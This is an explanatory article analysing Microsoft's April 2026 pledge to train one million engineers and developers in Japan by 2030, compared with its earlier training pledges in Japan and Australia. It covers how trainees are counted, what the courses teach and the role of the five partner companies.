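# Microsoft's pledge to train one million engineers and developers in Japan by 2030

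## What Microsoft promised in Tokyo on 3 April 2026

On 3 April 2026, Microsoft announced that it would invest $10 billion (about ¥1.6 trillion) in Japan from 2026 through 2029. As part of this package, it promised to train one million engineers and developers in the country by 2030, working with the Japanese technology companies Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data and SoftBank. This one-million pledge follows a broader one from April 2024, when Microsoft (2024) promised to train three million workers in Japan within three years.

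Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, presented the plan to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi in Tokyo on 3 April 2026, during what the Prime Minister's Office of Japan (2026) recorded as a courtesy call. Smith told her, "We are making the biggest investment decision in Japan," according to a Kyodo News report carried in Bernama's *Microsoft to make US$10 bln AI-related investment in Japan* (2026). Takaichi called the plan "very meaningful" for Japan's data sovereignty, roughly a country's control over its own data.

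Accounts differ slightly on how Takaichi described the investment. In Microsoft's announcement that day, she calls it the company's largest ever in Japan. Jiji Press, relying on an official with access to the meeting, quoted her as calling it "one of the largest-ever investments in Japan". The first version is easy to believe, since Microsoft's 2024 package came to $2.9 billion.

Four others posed with Smith and Takaichi at their meeting, according to the photo caption in Channels TV's *Microsoft-Japan* (2026): Miki Tsusaka, president of Microsoft Japan; Junichi Miyakawa, head of the telecommunications company SoftBank Corp.; Kunihiro Tanaka, head of the cloud company Sakura Internet; and Toshiro Ino, a vice minister at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. SoftBank and Sakura Internet are the two firms that will supply computing capacity under the plan. SoftBank was the only one of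 the five companies in the training pledge whose chief executive was in the picture.

Microsoft divided the package into three "pillars": Technology, Trust and Talent. Technology means computing capacity inside Japan, in both Microsoft's own data centres and those of Japanese firms. Trust is mostly cybersecurity. Microsoft and Japan's National Cybersecurity Office will share intelligence about threats to catch attacks earlier, and the company's Digital Crimes Unit will work more closely with the National Police Agency to find and dismantle the systems that criminals use. The unit and the police already worked together in 2025, in an international operation against scam networks in India. Talent is the training, which Microsoft presents as a response to METI's forecast that Japan will be short of 3.26 million AI and robotics workers by 2040.

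The headings overlap. Microsoft put a $1 million programme of research grants, a fellowship for young researchers and AI courses for scientists under Trust, though the last two are plainly training. The grant programme is also the only part of the new package that Microsoft priced separately.

Sources differ on the length of the investment period. Kyodo reported four years, which fits the calendar years 2026 to 2029. In *日本の電機産業でAIリスキリングを主導する労働組合*, a later profile in Japanese and English of a trade union's AI courses, Microsoft wrote that the $10 billion would come over "the next three years". Three years from the announcement end in April 2029, so the two end dates could be almost nine months apart, or Microsoft may have rounded the figure in the profile.

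### Cloud computing and why its location matters

A cloud provider owns large data centres and rents out computing power, storage and software over a network. Customers pay for what they use, so a bank or a ministry can run a new service without buying the machines for it. Microsoft's cloud is called Azure. Cloud providers now also rent out GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Developers use large numbers of them to train and run AI models.

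Customers reach the cloud over a network, so the machines can be almost anywhere. For many purposes nobody minds where they are, but a government does when the data are police files, medical records or factory designs. This raises two separate worries, which people tend to confuse.

GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing software code, now offers Japanese business customers data residency, a guarantee that their code stays on machines in Japan.

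The other worry is who controls the data, wherever they are stored. Kyodo's report describes data sovereignty as the principle that data should be subject to the laws of the country where they are generated, collected or stored. Data residency helps with that but doesn't guarantee it, because a foreign company that runs a data centre in Tokyo has to answer to the courts and government of its home country as well as obey Japanese law.

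Under the plan's Technology pillar, two Japanese firms, Sakura Internet and SoftBank, provide the GPUs, and customers use them through Azure while the data remain in Japan. According to the Reuters report *Microsoft to invest $10 billion in Japan for AI and cyber defence* (Kim, 2026), the purpose is to let companies and government agencies keep sensitive data in the country while still using Azure's services. Jiji Press wrote that important data could stay "under domestic management". Microsoft said two kinds of work often need hardware under a Japanese operator: AI for robots and precision manufacturing, and the development of Japan's own large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

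It is debatable whether a country fully controls its data when access still runs through an American company's platform. Takaichi was content with the arrangement. In the remarks that Microsoft published, she singled out the use of Sakura Internet's and SoftBank's GPUs as significant for data sovereignty, but she did not mention the training. Takuya Hirai, a member of the House of Representatives who leads a party body on digital policy, did mention it, praising the plan for developing both infrastructure and "human capital".

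### The training on offer

Microsoft calls this kind of teaching "skilling", which covers anything from a short online lesson to a hands-on course. The package contains several skilling programmes, which differ greatly in size and in how firmly Microsoft committed to them. The largest after the one-million pledge is for members of Denki Rengo, the Japanese Electrical, Electronic and Information Union, a federation of more than 180 unions with about 580,000 members.

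| Who is taught | How many | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and developers | One million by 2030 | Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data and SoftBank |
| Members of Denki Rengo | "Access" for about 580,000 | Denki Rengo |
| Local governments, companies and educational institutions in Kyushu | No figure | Kyushu Semiconductor Human Resource Development Consortium |
| Researchers, including research fellows | No figure | None named |
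| Educators and nonprofit organisations | No figure | None named |

Only two rows have numbers, and the relation between those two numbers is where the announcement becomes hard to read.

### One million of whom?

Microsoft stated its target twice, in different words. In the opening paragraph of the announcement, the company promises to train "more than one million engineers, developers, and workers" in Japan's most strategically important industries by 2030. The later Talent section omits "more than" and "workers" and adds the five partner companies, with whom Microsoft commits to training "one million engineers and developers" by the same date.

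The announcement includes a large programme for Denki Rengo's 580,000 members, whom Microsoft calls "workers". That word makes it unclear whether they count towards the million or are additional to it.

If the union's members count toward the one million, the opening paragraph gives a total for everybody, and the union could supply more than half of it. If all 580,000 members took a course, the five partner companies would have to train only 420,000 engineers and developers. At least one outlet read the announcement roughly this way. Pulse 2.0's *Microsoft* article on the investment describes a single group of one million engineers, developers and workers, trained through "major enterprises and industry groups".

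If the union's members are additional to the million, Microsoft and the five partner companies would have to train a million engineers and developers between them, and the two programmes would reach as many as 1.58 million people. Jiji Press leaned towards this reading. It attributed the whole million to the five companies and added, as a separate item, that Microsoft "also plans to provide AI skilling across the country".

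The second reading fits the text better. The passage under Talent is more specific, giving a number, a deadline, a description of the trainees and a list of partners that doesn't include the union. If the 580,000 union members counted toward the million, that passage would be wrong unless nearly all of them were engineers or developers whom the five companies had helped to train. Both passages can be true if the members are extra, because 1.58 million is "more than one million".

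A company expecting to train 1.58 million people would normally give that number in its first paragraph. Microsoft probably didn't because it is promising the two groups different things. It is committing to train one million engineers and developers, but for the union's 580,000 members it is "creating access" to foundational courses. A member who never opens a lesson has still had access, so the 580,000 figure counts people offered courses and shouldn't be added to a target for people trained.

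The history of the union programme is another reason to keep the numbers separate. Its pilot began in October 2025, six months before Smith's visit. Microsoft's later profile of the programme placed it within the company's broader commitment to Japan, including the $2.9 billion investment of 2024. The profile also mentioned the new $10 billion, but not the one-million pledge. This omission is only weak evidence, since the profile is a promotional piece about the union and didn't need to discuss the pledge, but it would have been a natural place to say that the members were part of the million.

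None of this binds Microsoft when it reports results. If by the deadline 600,000 engineers and developers have taken courses with the five companies and 450,000 union members have taken the foundational ones, for a total of 1.05 million, Microsoft could accurately say that it had trained more than one million engineers, developers and workers. That would meet the promise in its opening paragraph but fall 400,000 people short of the one under Talent. Anyone checking the pledge in 2030 will therefore need a separate figure for engineers and developers.

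Even then, some people could be counted twice. Denki Rengo organises employees in electrical, electronics and information businesses, where many engineers and developers work. A programmer who takes an introductory course through the union and an Azure course through an employer might be counted once or twice in the results, and Microsoft has published no rule for such cases.

### How "engineers" became "AI engineers"

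Some coverage also changed the promise by calling the trainees AI engineers or AI developers. Index.vn, a Vietnamese news site, put "1 million AI engineers" in the headline of *Microsoft cites Japan AI labor shortage* (2026), but the article described AI skills for about a million engineers and developers. Jiji Press wrote of "one million AI developers and engineers". Reuters was more careful, and Kim used "engineers and developers".

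Microsoft did not use the term "AI engineers" in its announcement, which usually means people whose job is to build AI systems. The courses in the pledge include Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications, which is close to that work. But they also cover Azure in general, GitHub, GitHub Copilot (an AI assistant for writing software) and Microsoft 365 Copilot (an AI assistant in office programs such as Word and Excel). An engineer who learns to summarise a meeting with Microsoft 365 Copilot has received AI training in Microsoft's sense, but has not become an AI engineer in the usual sense.

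The looser wording, "one million AI engineers", also suggests that Microsoft is about to fill nearly a third of the forecast shortage of 3.26 million AI and robotics workers. The actual wording doesn't support this, because the people trained may well be engineers and developers already, in which case the training changes what they can do but adds nobody to the workforce.

### When is "by 2030"?

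Microsoft did not specify whether "by 2030" means by the start or the end of that year. The start of 2030 is about 45 months after the announcement, and the end is about 57. Microsoft and its partners would have to train some 22,000 people a month to reach one million by the start of the year, or about 17,500 a month to reach it by the end.

The investment period slightly favors the earlier date. If the $10 billion runs through 2029 and the training is part of the same package, as Kim reported, both would finish at the start of 2030. With the later date, the last year of training would come after the investment had ended, and Microsoft has not said how it would pay for that year. But a company with a target of "by 2030" has an incentive to use the whole year, and few people would say it had missed the deadline if it announced success in December 2030.

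Microsoft also did not say when it starts counting trainees, so it is unclear whether an engineer who finished one of its Azure courses in March 2026, a few weeks before Smith's visit, counts toward the million.

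## The earlier pledge to train three million people in Japan

Microsoft has already made one large training pledge in Japan and says it met it, so that pledge is the best guide to how the company may run the new program and count the people trained. On 9 April 2024, during Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's state visit to the United States, Microsoft said it would train three million full-time and part-time workers across Japan within three years. It announced the pledge alongside $2.9 billion of infrastructure spending, with no separate budget for the training.

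The trainees were to learn "to build and work with AI technologies", a description broad enough to cover both a programmer who writes AI software and a clerk who drafts letters with a chatbot. Microsoft was also vague about who the trainees would be. It referred to workers in one paragraph and "more than 3 million people" in another, and its plans included students and vocational high schools, most of whose pupils do neither kind of work.

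### What Microsoft offered

Some of the teaching was open to anyone. In 2024 Microsoft promised to work with the United Nations Institute for Training and Research to provide free lessons on digital skills, AI and cybersecurity. In January 2025 it launched AI Skills Navigator in Japan, a website that helps people find a suitable course. When Microsoft introduced the site in South Africa, it described a free portal with an assessment that guides what visitors learn next. A visitor can therefore complete the assessment without taking a course. In November 2026 Microsoft (2026) advertised new ways to practise with AI and on-demand labs on the site, but these came too late for the Japanese target.

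Microsoft's March 2025 update, *Accelerating Japan’s growth with AI*, describes two more courses. One is a "micro degree" with the United Nations University that covers the basics of AI in less than ten hours. It is the only item in the programme whose length Microsoft published. The other course, from Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn, taught AI skills to managers and was free until December 2025.

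Microsoft had a separate track for developers, which offered courses, workshops and reference architectures (designs that a company can follow when it builds an AI system). It added GitHub Copilot to the courses and gave start-ups resources through a separate scheme. This track is the closest precedent for the one-million pledge, but Microsoft has not said how many of the three million were developers, so it is unclear whether training a million engineers and developers would be a large increase.

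Code; Without Barriers, a Microsoft programme for women who want to work with AI, came to Japan under the pledge. The only statistic Microsoft published about learners comes from this programme. In *日本マイクロソフト 社長年頭挨拶* (2025), a New Year message, Microsoft Japan's president, Miki Tsusaka, wrote that 80% of participants had their first experience of generative AI in the programme. She did not say how many women took part or what they could do afterwards. By January 2026 the programme was also open to people with disabilities.

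The rest was for organisations. Small and medium-sized businesses could attend seminars and consultations at "Microsoft Bases" around the country, where partner companies helped teach the basics of AI. Local governments could get tailored programmes on introducing and using AI tools, and public bodies could take a free security course called CyberSmart AI.

This training is hard to separate from sales. A city office that buys Microsoft's AI tools needs someone to show its staff how to use them, and most suppliers would do that anyway. If Microsoft counted those staff, some of the three million would have been trained without the pledge. Microsoft also said in 2024 that it would "continue with established programs" for companies and governments, so part of the training was already under way when the count began.

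### Three million in sixteen months

Tsusaka announced the result in her next New Year message, Microsoft Japan's *日本マイクロソフト 2026 年社長年頭挨拶* (2026). Microsoft had reached three million people one year early according to the Japanese text, and "over a year" early according to the English text. In its later profile of the Denki Rengo courses, Microsoft said it had passed the target in 16 months, which puts the date around August 2025, about 20 months before the deadline. By 3 April 2026 the total had passed 3.4 million.

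Microsoft trained three million people in 16 months, or about 187,500 a month, more than twice the roughly 83,000 a month its original plan required. Training that many people in workshops of 50 would have taken 3,750 workshops a month, so nearly all of them must have learned through online lessons or through large organisations that put many people through a course at once.

There is weak evidence that Microsoft reached a large part of the three million in the spring and summer of 2025. AI Skills Navigator launched in Japan nine months into the 16 that Microsoft took to reach the total, and the managers' course followed in March 2025, with about five months left. At a steady pace, Microsoft would have passed two million by its March update, less than a third of the way into the three years, and would have had good reason to announce it. The update gives no running total, and in it Microsoft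 wrote that it would try to reach "more people more quickly". However, companies leave figures out for many reasons.

The pace then dropped. Microsoft added about 400,000 people between August 2025 and the April 2026 announcement, or roughly 50,000 a month. It did not say when it counted the 3.4 million. If that was the total at the end of 2025, the pace was about 90,000 a month, still less than half the earlier pace. Microsoft may have put less effort into the training once it had met the target, or the people who were easiest to reach may already have taken a course.

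All of these figures are far above the 17,500 to 22,000 people a month that the new pledge requires. Microsoft would train one million people in under six months at 187,500 a month, and in 20 months even at 50,000 a month.

It makes sense for the new target to be lower, because Japan has far fewer engineers and developers than workers overall, and Microsoft has promised them some hands-on teaching, which takes more effort per person. But Microsoft has not said how much of the teaching will be hands-on. If a short online lesson counts, one million is an easy target for a company that reached three million people in 16 months.

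### What counted as one person trained

Suppose an employer offers its 2,000 staff a Microsoft course on AI. Of these, 600 open it, 200 finish it and 150 pass the final test. Microsoft could add 2,000, 600, 200 or 150 people to its total, depending on how it counts participants.

It has not published the rule for Japan, and its descriptions of the target and the result have changed over time.

| Source | Microsoft's description |
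|---|---|
| Microsoft, April 2024 | "training 3 million full-time and part-time workers" |
| Microsoft Japan, January 2025 | "the provision of reskilling opportunities for 3 million people" |
| Microsoft Japan, January 2026 | "helping to skill three million people" |
| Microsoft, April 2026 | "helped more than 3.4 million people in Japan develop AI skills" |
| Microsoft, later profile, English text | "helped skill 3.4 million people in AI" |
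| Microsoft, later profile, Japanese text | Gave 3.4 million people the opportunity to learn AI |

The last two rows come from the same document and concern the same 3.4 million people. Someone reading the English would conclude that these people had gained new skills, while someone reading the Japanese would conclude only that they had had the chance to.

Tsusaka wrote of "providing opportunities" in both Japanese and English in January 2025, when the target was still open. The idea of counting opportunities therefore doesn't come from translation, although a Japanese company might well use that phrase where an American one would write "training". Her 2026 message is slightly less clear, because its Japanese text describes the goal as providing reskilling to three million people, and that sentence doesn't mention opportunities.

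"Opportunity" can't mean access alone, though, because AI Skills Navigator is free and Microsoft could then have counted almost everyone in Japan on the day the site opened. The 3.4 million are most likely people who signed up for or took part in something, perhaps briefly. They may have registered for a course, attended a seminar, or been enrolled by their employer or school. Some of them surely finished a course, but Microsoft has given no reason to think that all of them did.

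In its announcements, updates and New Year messages on the Japanese pledge from 2024 to 2026, Microsoft did not say who counted as trained, set a minimum length of training or publish test results. The only completion rate it gave was for a hackathon run by Tokyo's board of education, not for the pledge's training. Microsoft reported in its March 2025 update that every student in the hackathon had finished a project, and it presented the event as an example of a customer using its products. No outside audit of the 3.4 million figure has come to light.

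Microsoft also did not explain how it counts people who take more than one course. A woman who joins Code; Without Barriers, then uses AI Skills Navigator and later takes the managers' course on LinkedIn has three sets of records. To count her once, Microsoft would have to match those records across programmes it runs with different partners, and she may have used a work address for one and a private address for another. If it instead added up the totals from each programme, 3.4 million would be a count of course places, and the number of people would be lower.

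For Japan, Microsoft published neither the number of people who completed training nor the number who earned a credential, though it uses these stricter measures in some other programmes. When it launched Microsoft Elevate, its organisation for schools, nonprofits and training, in July 2025, it set a worldwide goal of helping 20 million people earn a credential in AI skills within two years. An outsider could in principle check that total, because a person either has a credential or doesn't. In Saudi Arabia, Microsoft (2026) reported that more than 800,000 people had "completed" essential AI training. That figure excludes people who signed up and never came back, although it doesn't show how long the training was.

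### The same promise in Australia and New Zealand

Later in April 2026, Microsoft promised to give three million Australians "workforce-ready AI skills" as part of a A$25 billion investment. In a separate statement, it said it had met two earlier Australian pledges ahead of schedule. The second, which Microsoft (2024) announced in Sydney in December 2024, also covered New Zealand. Microsoft has also made separate pledges for New Zealand, which it enlarged in 2026.

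| Pledge | Made | Deadline | Result Microsoft reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 Australians | October 2023 | Two years | Met early |
| One million people in Australia and New Zealand | December 2024 | "By 2026" | Met early |
| 100,000 New Zealanders | December 2024 | End of 2026 | Three quarters reached by mid-2026 |
| Three million Australians | April 2026 | End of 2028 | None yet |
| A further 200,000 New Zealanders | 2026 | End of 2028 | None yet |

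In Japan, Microsoft also reported meeting a target early and then announced another. But the Japanese target fell from three million people to one million engineers and developers, whereas each Australian pledge was larger than the last. This mildly suggests that Microsoft means something more demanding by the new Japanese pledge, since it could have promised to train more than three million people if it only wanted a bigger headline.

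Microsoft gave more detail about its numbers in Australia than in Japan. The Institute of Applied Technology Digital, which teaches short courses that Microsoft helped create with a public training provider and two universities, had reached 500,000 enrolments. Large employers such as Telstra and Westpac had trained 150,000 "workforce learners" in the past year. A programme with the training company Akkodis had taught more than 14,500 people in businesses and another 10,000 educators and students. Deadly Coders, an Indigenous-led organisation, had "reached" 5,328 students and 147 teachers.

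These figures show that Microsoft's records count different things. Someone who signs up for three of the institute's courses counts as three enrolments. A "learner" seems to mean one person, but Microsoft did not say whether the learners finished. A student Deadly Coders reached may have had one lesson or many.

The figures add up to at most about 680,000 people, because someone may have enrolled more than once or appear in more than one figure. Microsoft didn't offer them as a breakdown of its one million, and they would make a poor one, because the institute already had 180,000 of its enrolments when Microsoft made that pledge. The rest of the million must have come from programmes for which Microsoft gave no figures. The public therefore knows more about where some of the trainees came from in Australia than in Japan, but equally little about what qualifies a person to be counted.

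Descriptions of who would be trained have shifted in Australia too. In *New agreement on AI collaboration with Microsoft*, Australia's industry minister, Ayres, and an assistant minister, Charlton, welcomed a plan to train three million Australian workers. Microsoft's plan also covers schools and community groups, much as its pledge to Japanese "workers" extended to students. Some analysts warned that the announcement of the overall package was heavy on promoting Copilot and light on the direct economic benefits, according to Information Age's *Microsoft to invest 25b in Australia by 2029*.

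Microsoft's two pledges in New Zealand promise different things. The first was to help 100,000 people build AI and digital skills. The second is for "opening access" to a further 200,000, which is close to the phrase Microsoft used for the members of Denki Rengo. Taken literally, the second is easier to keep, even though it covers twice as many people.

The Australian pledges also bear on what "by 2030" means in Japan. In December 2024 Microsoft set a target of training one million people "by 2026", which at least one trade article, techpartner.news' *Microsoft ramps up AI skills push in Australia & New Zealand*, took to mean the end of 2026. When Microsoft reported in April 2026 that it had met the target, it gave the deadline as the end of 2025. In the same statement it promised to train three million Australians "by 2028", and in a separate statement that day it explained that this meant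 the end of 2028. If Microsoft also takes "by 2030" to mean the end of the year, engineers and developers in Japan who take its courses as late as December 2030 will count towards the million.

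## The programme for one million engineers with five Japanese companies

In its April 2026 announcement, Microsoft said it would train the one million engineers and developers with the five partner companies. The training will cover Azure, Microsoft Foundry, GitHub, GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot in "online and hands-on formats". Microsoft calls the partners "a significant share of Japan's enterprise technology capacity" and looks forward to a stronger supply of talent.

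Microsoft didn't give course titles, hours or the language of instruction, and it didn't mention a test. Its existing training on the same five products is the best guide to the content. The partner companies may write some material of their own, but they have little need for a new introduction to Azure because several already exist.

### What the five subjects teach

Azure is the broadest subject. An engineer who needs a server for a new system can pick a virtual machine and a database from a menu, decide who has access to them, and have both running within the hour. Choosing well is the difficult part, because a large machine accidentally left on all weekend keeps adding to the bill, and one wrong setting can expose a customer's files to the internet.

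Azure AI Innovation Week, a four-day online course that Microsoft ran in Japanese, gives a fair idea of the range of training (Microsoft, 2024). The first day was for people who had never used Azure. It ran from 11 a.m. to 6 p.m. and covered basic cloud concepts, setting up services, moving existing systems to Azure and controlling costs. The later days covered AI and data analysis, the infrastructure that AI runs on, and building or modernising applications. Microsoft invited business decision-makers and school IT staff to the first day as well as engineers, so attendance that day is weak evidence of a person's job.

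Developers use Microsoft Foundry to build applications around an AI model. Suppose a manufacturer wants its repair technicians to be able to ask questions about thousands of pages of manuals. In Foundry, a developer chooses a language model and loads the manuals into a searchable index. When a technician types a question, the application finds the most relevant passages in the index and sends them to the model with the question. The model writes an answer from those passages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

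A competent developer can build a first version in an afternoon. Making it reliable takes much longer, because she has to write test questions with known answers, keep technicians from seeing documents they aren't authorized to read, and decide what happens when the manuals don't contain the answer. An AI agent needs still more care because it can act as well as answer. If it can order a spare part, somebody has to limit what it may order and keep a record of what it did.

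On GitHub, a programmer makes a separate copy of the code, changes it, and proposes the change to her colleagues. One of them reviews it while the system runs automatic tests. If the reviewer approves and the tests pass, they merge the change into the main version. Of the five subjects, GitHub probably teaches the skills that transfer most easily to other services, because it is built around Git, a free program that its rivals use too.

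GitHub Copilot writes code inside that process. In a one-hour online class in February 2025, Microsoft had beginners build a small AI web application in Python with Copilot's help. Its newer classes include *Code with Intelligence*, a three-part series for developers, and *Let's Learn GitHub Copilot App*, four beginners' sessions on an application that Microsoft describes as an "all-in-one control center". As assistants have taken on longer tasks, the skill has moved from accepting or rejecting single lines to describing a task precisely and then checking everything the assistant changed, which requires being able to read the code.

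Microsoft 365 Copilot is the only one of the five products that people can use without knowing how to program, though engineers may well find it useful for drafting specifications in Word. Microsoft hasn't said whether a trainee must study all five products or just one. If one is enough, an employee could count towards the million after learning only how to write better emails with Copilot.

Language is an obstacle, because *Code with Intelligence* is in English and the *Let's Learn* sessions are in English and Spanish. The February 2025 class also began at 8 p.m. UTC, which is 5 a.m. in Tokyo, though Microsoft offered a recording. Some Japanese engineers will manage in English, but a programme for a million will have to rely mainly on courses in Japanese, like the week in December 2024.

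All five subjects are Microsoft products, but some of the knowledge is easier to apply to other companies' products than the rest. An advertorial on the IT services company DXC, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *AI導入を成果に変える鍵は「人」 DXCが実践するHuman+の人材育成*, describes a course in which new recruits in Japan build a RAG application. They write the code with GitHub Copilot but build the retrieval on Amazon's cloud. The ideas behind RAG are the same on Amazon's cloud as on Microsoft's Azure, but the menus, prices and security settings that fill much of an Azure course are different.

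The curriculum also barely covers some kinds of AI work in Japan. Fujitsu (2026) announced in July that it was exploring business in "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines, with the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa Electric and Kawasaki Heavy Industries. The partners plan a shared robot-control platform that uses Nvidia's technology. An engineer on that project could use GitHub every day and still need to learn robot control outside the programme.

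### From first lesson to certificate

The learner in this example is fictional, but Microsoft has run or advertised each of the courses, and the exam is real. Suppose a programmer in Nagoya works for a small software firm that takes subcontracts from one of the five companies. She maintains a Java parts-ordering system that runs on the client's own servers. In spring 2027, the larger company offers her a place on the programme.

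She starts with an online training day like the one for Azure beginners. In 2024 Microsoft asked people to register separately for each session that day, so she might fill in the form five times. By the evening she can explain what moving the ordering system to Azure would involve and roughly what the cost would depend on, but she hasn't built anything yet.

A few weeks later she takes a practical class similar to the one from February 2025. She builds a small web application in Python with Flask, a free web toolkit, and learns to ask Copilot for a function and test the code it returns. Her own system is in Java, so she has to work out for herself how much of the class applies to her job.

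Her first full day of hands-on work is at a local event. Microsoft currently advertises a series called Build //localhost, where participants use Foundry and GitHub Copilot to build AI applications and deploy them on Azure. She builds an assistant that uses a set of catalogues to answer questions about spare parts.

DXC's course gives some idea of what such a day is like for a novice. Its recruits build a chatbot that answers questions about an imaginary café. The instructor, Nagai, compares an ordinary language model to a wandering traveller and one with access to documents to a great sage with a library. He told the magazine that he cared less about complete accuracy than about giving people a "hook" for when they meet the technology on a real project, which is a sensible but modest aim for a first course.

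In the summer she studies in the evenings and takes GH-300, the multiple-choice exam for GitHub's Copilot certificate. If she passes, she has shown that she knows what Copilot can do, how it handles data and where it tends to go wrong, but not that she can move a parts-ordering system to Azure, which would take months of supervised practice to learn.

If the client doesn't let her use AI assistants on its code, she will go on maintaining the system as before, even after the training. Microsoft hasn't published how it counts trainees, so it could add her to the million after the first online session or only after the exam, several months of study later.

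Certificates also become outdated. A slide deck from Avanade (2026), a consulting firm set up by Accenture and Microsoft, includes the profile of an engineer who holds GH-300 and AI-100, an Azure AI exam that Microsoft withdrew in 2021. The older certificate is still some evidence of his skills, but it covers Azure's AI services as they were before ChatGPT. Someone who finishes a Copilot course in 2026 will count towards the total in 2030, however much Copilot has changed by then.

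### The five companies

Four of the five partners are systems integrators or have a large systems integration business. Many Japanese companies and public bodies don't employ enough programmers to build their own software, so they hire an integrator to design and write a system, connect it to their existing ones and maintain it for years. The fifth partner, SoftBank, is mainly a telecommunications company, though it also sells cloud and AI services to businesses.

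| Company | Main business | Staff worldwide, March 2025 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu | IT services and computer systems for companies and government | 110,000 |
| Hitachi | Railways, power grids, industrial equipment and IT services | 280,000 |
| NEC | IT services, telecommunications equipment and security systems | 100,000 |
| NTT Data | IT services and data centres | 200,000 |
| SoftBank Corp. | Mobile and internet services, with a growing AI business | 55,000 |

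Integrators are a natural channel for this training because they choose, or at least recommend, the cloud a customer's new system will run on. Microsoft also already knew the firms well. Its *AI Tour Tokyo Map* (2026), the floor plan for a conference in March, a few weeks before Smith's visit, lists NTT Data and Hitachi among the exhibitors and sponsors.

Hitachi had gone furthest. In June 2024 it announced a three-year collaboration with Microsoft on generative AI, which included a plan to train more than 50,000 "GenAI Professionals". If Microsoft counts people who qualify under that plan after April 2026, some of the million would have been trained without the new pledge. Microsoft hasn't said how the companies will divide the work. An equal split would give each company 200,000 people to train, about four times Hitachi's earlier goal. That would be strange, since SoftBank would have to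 train nearly four people for every one it employs.

Microsoft's announcement quotes only one leader from the five companies, SoftBank's Junichi Miyakawa, and he talked about computing capacity. It includes no statement from any partner about the training they are supposed to help deliver.

### Whose engineers are they?

Microsoft did not say whether the million people will be the five companies' own employees, their subcontractors, their customers or members of the public. Its phrase "in collaboration with" fits any of these, because the companies could be supplying the students or the teachers. But a million is too many for all of them to be the companies' own employees.

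The five companies together employed about 750,000 people worldwide in March 2025, but more than half of the staff at both Hitachi and NTT Data are outside Japan. Even if every employee of Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank worked in Japan, and many do not, the five would have at most about half a million people in the country, including accountants, salespeople and train builders. If all of them took a course, Microsoft would still need to train another half a million people from outside these companies.

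Subcontractors are the obvious source of trainees. When a Japanese bank orders a new system, the integrator it hires usually designs the system and manages the project, but passes much of the programming to smaller firms, which may hire still smaller ones. If the integrator wants to deliver the system on Azure, it needs all of these people to know Azure, and it has enough influence over them to get them onto a course. Training subcontractors would probably do more good than training the integrator's own staff, since small firms have less money for training and their programmers are less likely to have had any.

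The trainees could also include customers' staff. Integrators already teach clients to use the systems they install, so they could enrol a car maker's IT department with little extra effort. Microsoft wrote that the new programmes would extend its training into Japan's "enterprise technology workforce", a phrase that covers a car maker's IT staff as well as a programmer at Fujitsu but would be an odd description of the general public.

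Even so, the million may have to include people from well outside Japan's IT workforce. In a 2019 study, METI estimated that the country had about 1.03 million IT workers in 2018. The number has grown since, and if it has grown by a third, to about 1.4 million, Microsoft and its partners would have to train roughly seven in ten IT workers to reach their target from this group alone. Some of them work mainly with Amazon's or Google's cloud, and others maintain old mainframes and will retire before they need to use the cloud.

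A target of one million is easier to reach if "engineer" is defined broadly. Japanese companies use the word for people who design gearboxes as well as people who write software, and a mechanical engineer who learns Microsoft 365 Copilot would fit Microsoft's wording. Students who expect to become developers might fit too. On an open website, Microsoft would mostly have to rely on what people report about their own work.

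Most plausibly, the five companies would start with their own technical staff, whom they can require to attend, then bring in subcontractors and customers, and open online courses would make up the rest. This is a guess from the numbers. The proportions matter because large integrators would have trained many of their own engineers in Azure and AI tools without the pledge, while a programmer at a ten-person firm might never have had the chance.

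### How much teaching a million people need

Microsoft should not find it hard to reach enough people. It reported reaching 3.4 million in about two years under its 2024 pledge, six to eight times the monthly rate that the new pledge requires. It is harder to judge how much teaching each person can get.

Giving a million people a two-day practical workshop in classes of 25 would take 40,000 workshops, or 80,000 days of teaching. There are about 1,140 working days between April 2026 and the end of 2030, so about 70 instructors could do it if they taught every day. Finishing by the start of 2030 would take about 90. Instructors also need time to prepare and travel, so 200 is more realistic, and Microsoft and five companies of this size could find that many.

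The learners' time costs far more. Two days each for a million people is two million working days, or a full year's work for 8,300 people. Integrators usually charge customers for their engineers' time, so they can't bill for the days those engineers spend in training. A one-hour online lesson for the same million would take only a sixteenth as long. If the programme ends up being mostly short lessons, it will probably be because managers in the partner companies wouldn't release people for longer.

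Microsoft could settle much of this by publishing the average number of hours per trainee. That figure alone would let an outsider distinguish a programme of two-day workshops from one of short videos.

### What the companies gain

The integrators would need cloud engineers even without Microsoft's pledges. In November 2026 the market research firm Fuji Chimera Research Institute forecast that Japanese spending on public cloud services would grow from about ¥4.8 trillion in fiscal 2026 to ¥7.4 trillion in fiscal 2031. It also forecast that work related to the public cloud would overtake conventional work for the first time in a systems integration market of about ¥32 trillion. In *国内パブリッククラウドが7兆円規模へ、SI市場の逆転と生成AI需要が塗り替えるIT投資*, the technology blogger 林 (2026) considered this second forecast more important.

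林 also said that more customers now adapt their procedures to standard software instead of paying an integrator to write software that fits them. This is cheaper for the customer over time but leaves the integrator with less custom code to sell. An integrator that relied on that income has good reason to retrain the people who wrote the code.

Microsoft also offers its partners commercial help. Its chief partner officer, Nicole Dezen, said that the company's partner investments for the current financial year aim at "building capability, enabling go-to-market and generating co-sell" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft’s Nicole Dezen Unveils New Partner Strategy Built Around AI Transformation*). In co-selling, Microsoft's salespeople and the partner's approach the same customer together, which works poorly if the partner has few people who can build what they are selling.

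Certificates also count towards a partner's official status. Under the scoring Microsoft introduced in 2022, a company needs at least 70 points out of 100 to become a "Solutions Partner" in a particular field, and some points depend on how many of its staff hold Microsoft certificates. WinWire, a company within NTT Data, announced that it had earned Microsoft's Frontier Partner badge by holding several of these designations, along with more advanced specialisations.

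This incentive is real, but it can't explain a target of a million. The score is capped, and a company as large as NTT Data can reach the cap with a small fraction of its staff, so another 10,000 certificates would do little for its status. Smaller subcontractors stand to gain more, because a few newly certified engineers might determine whether they qualify at all.

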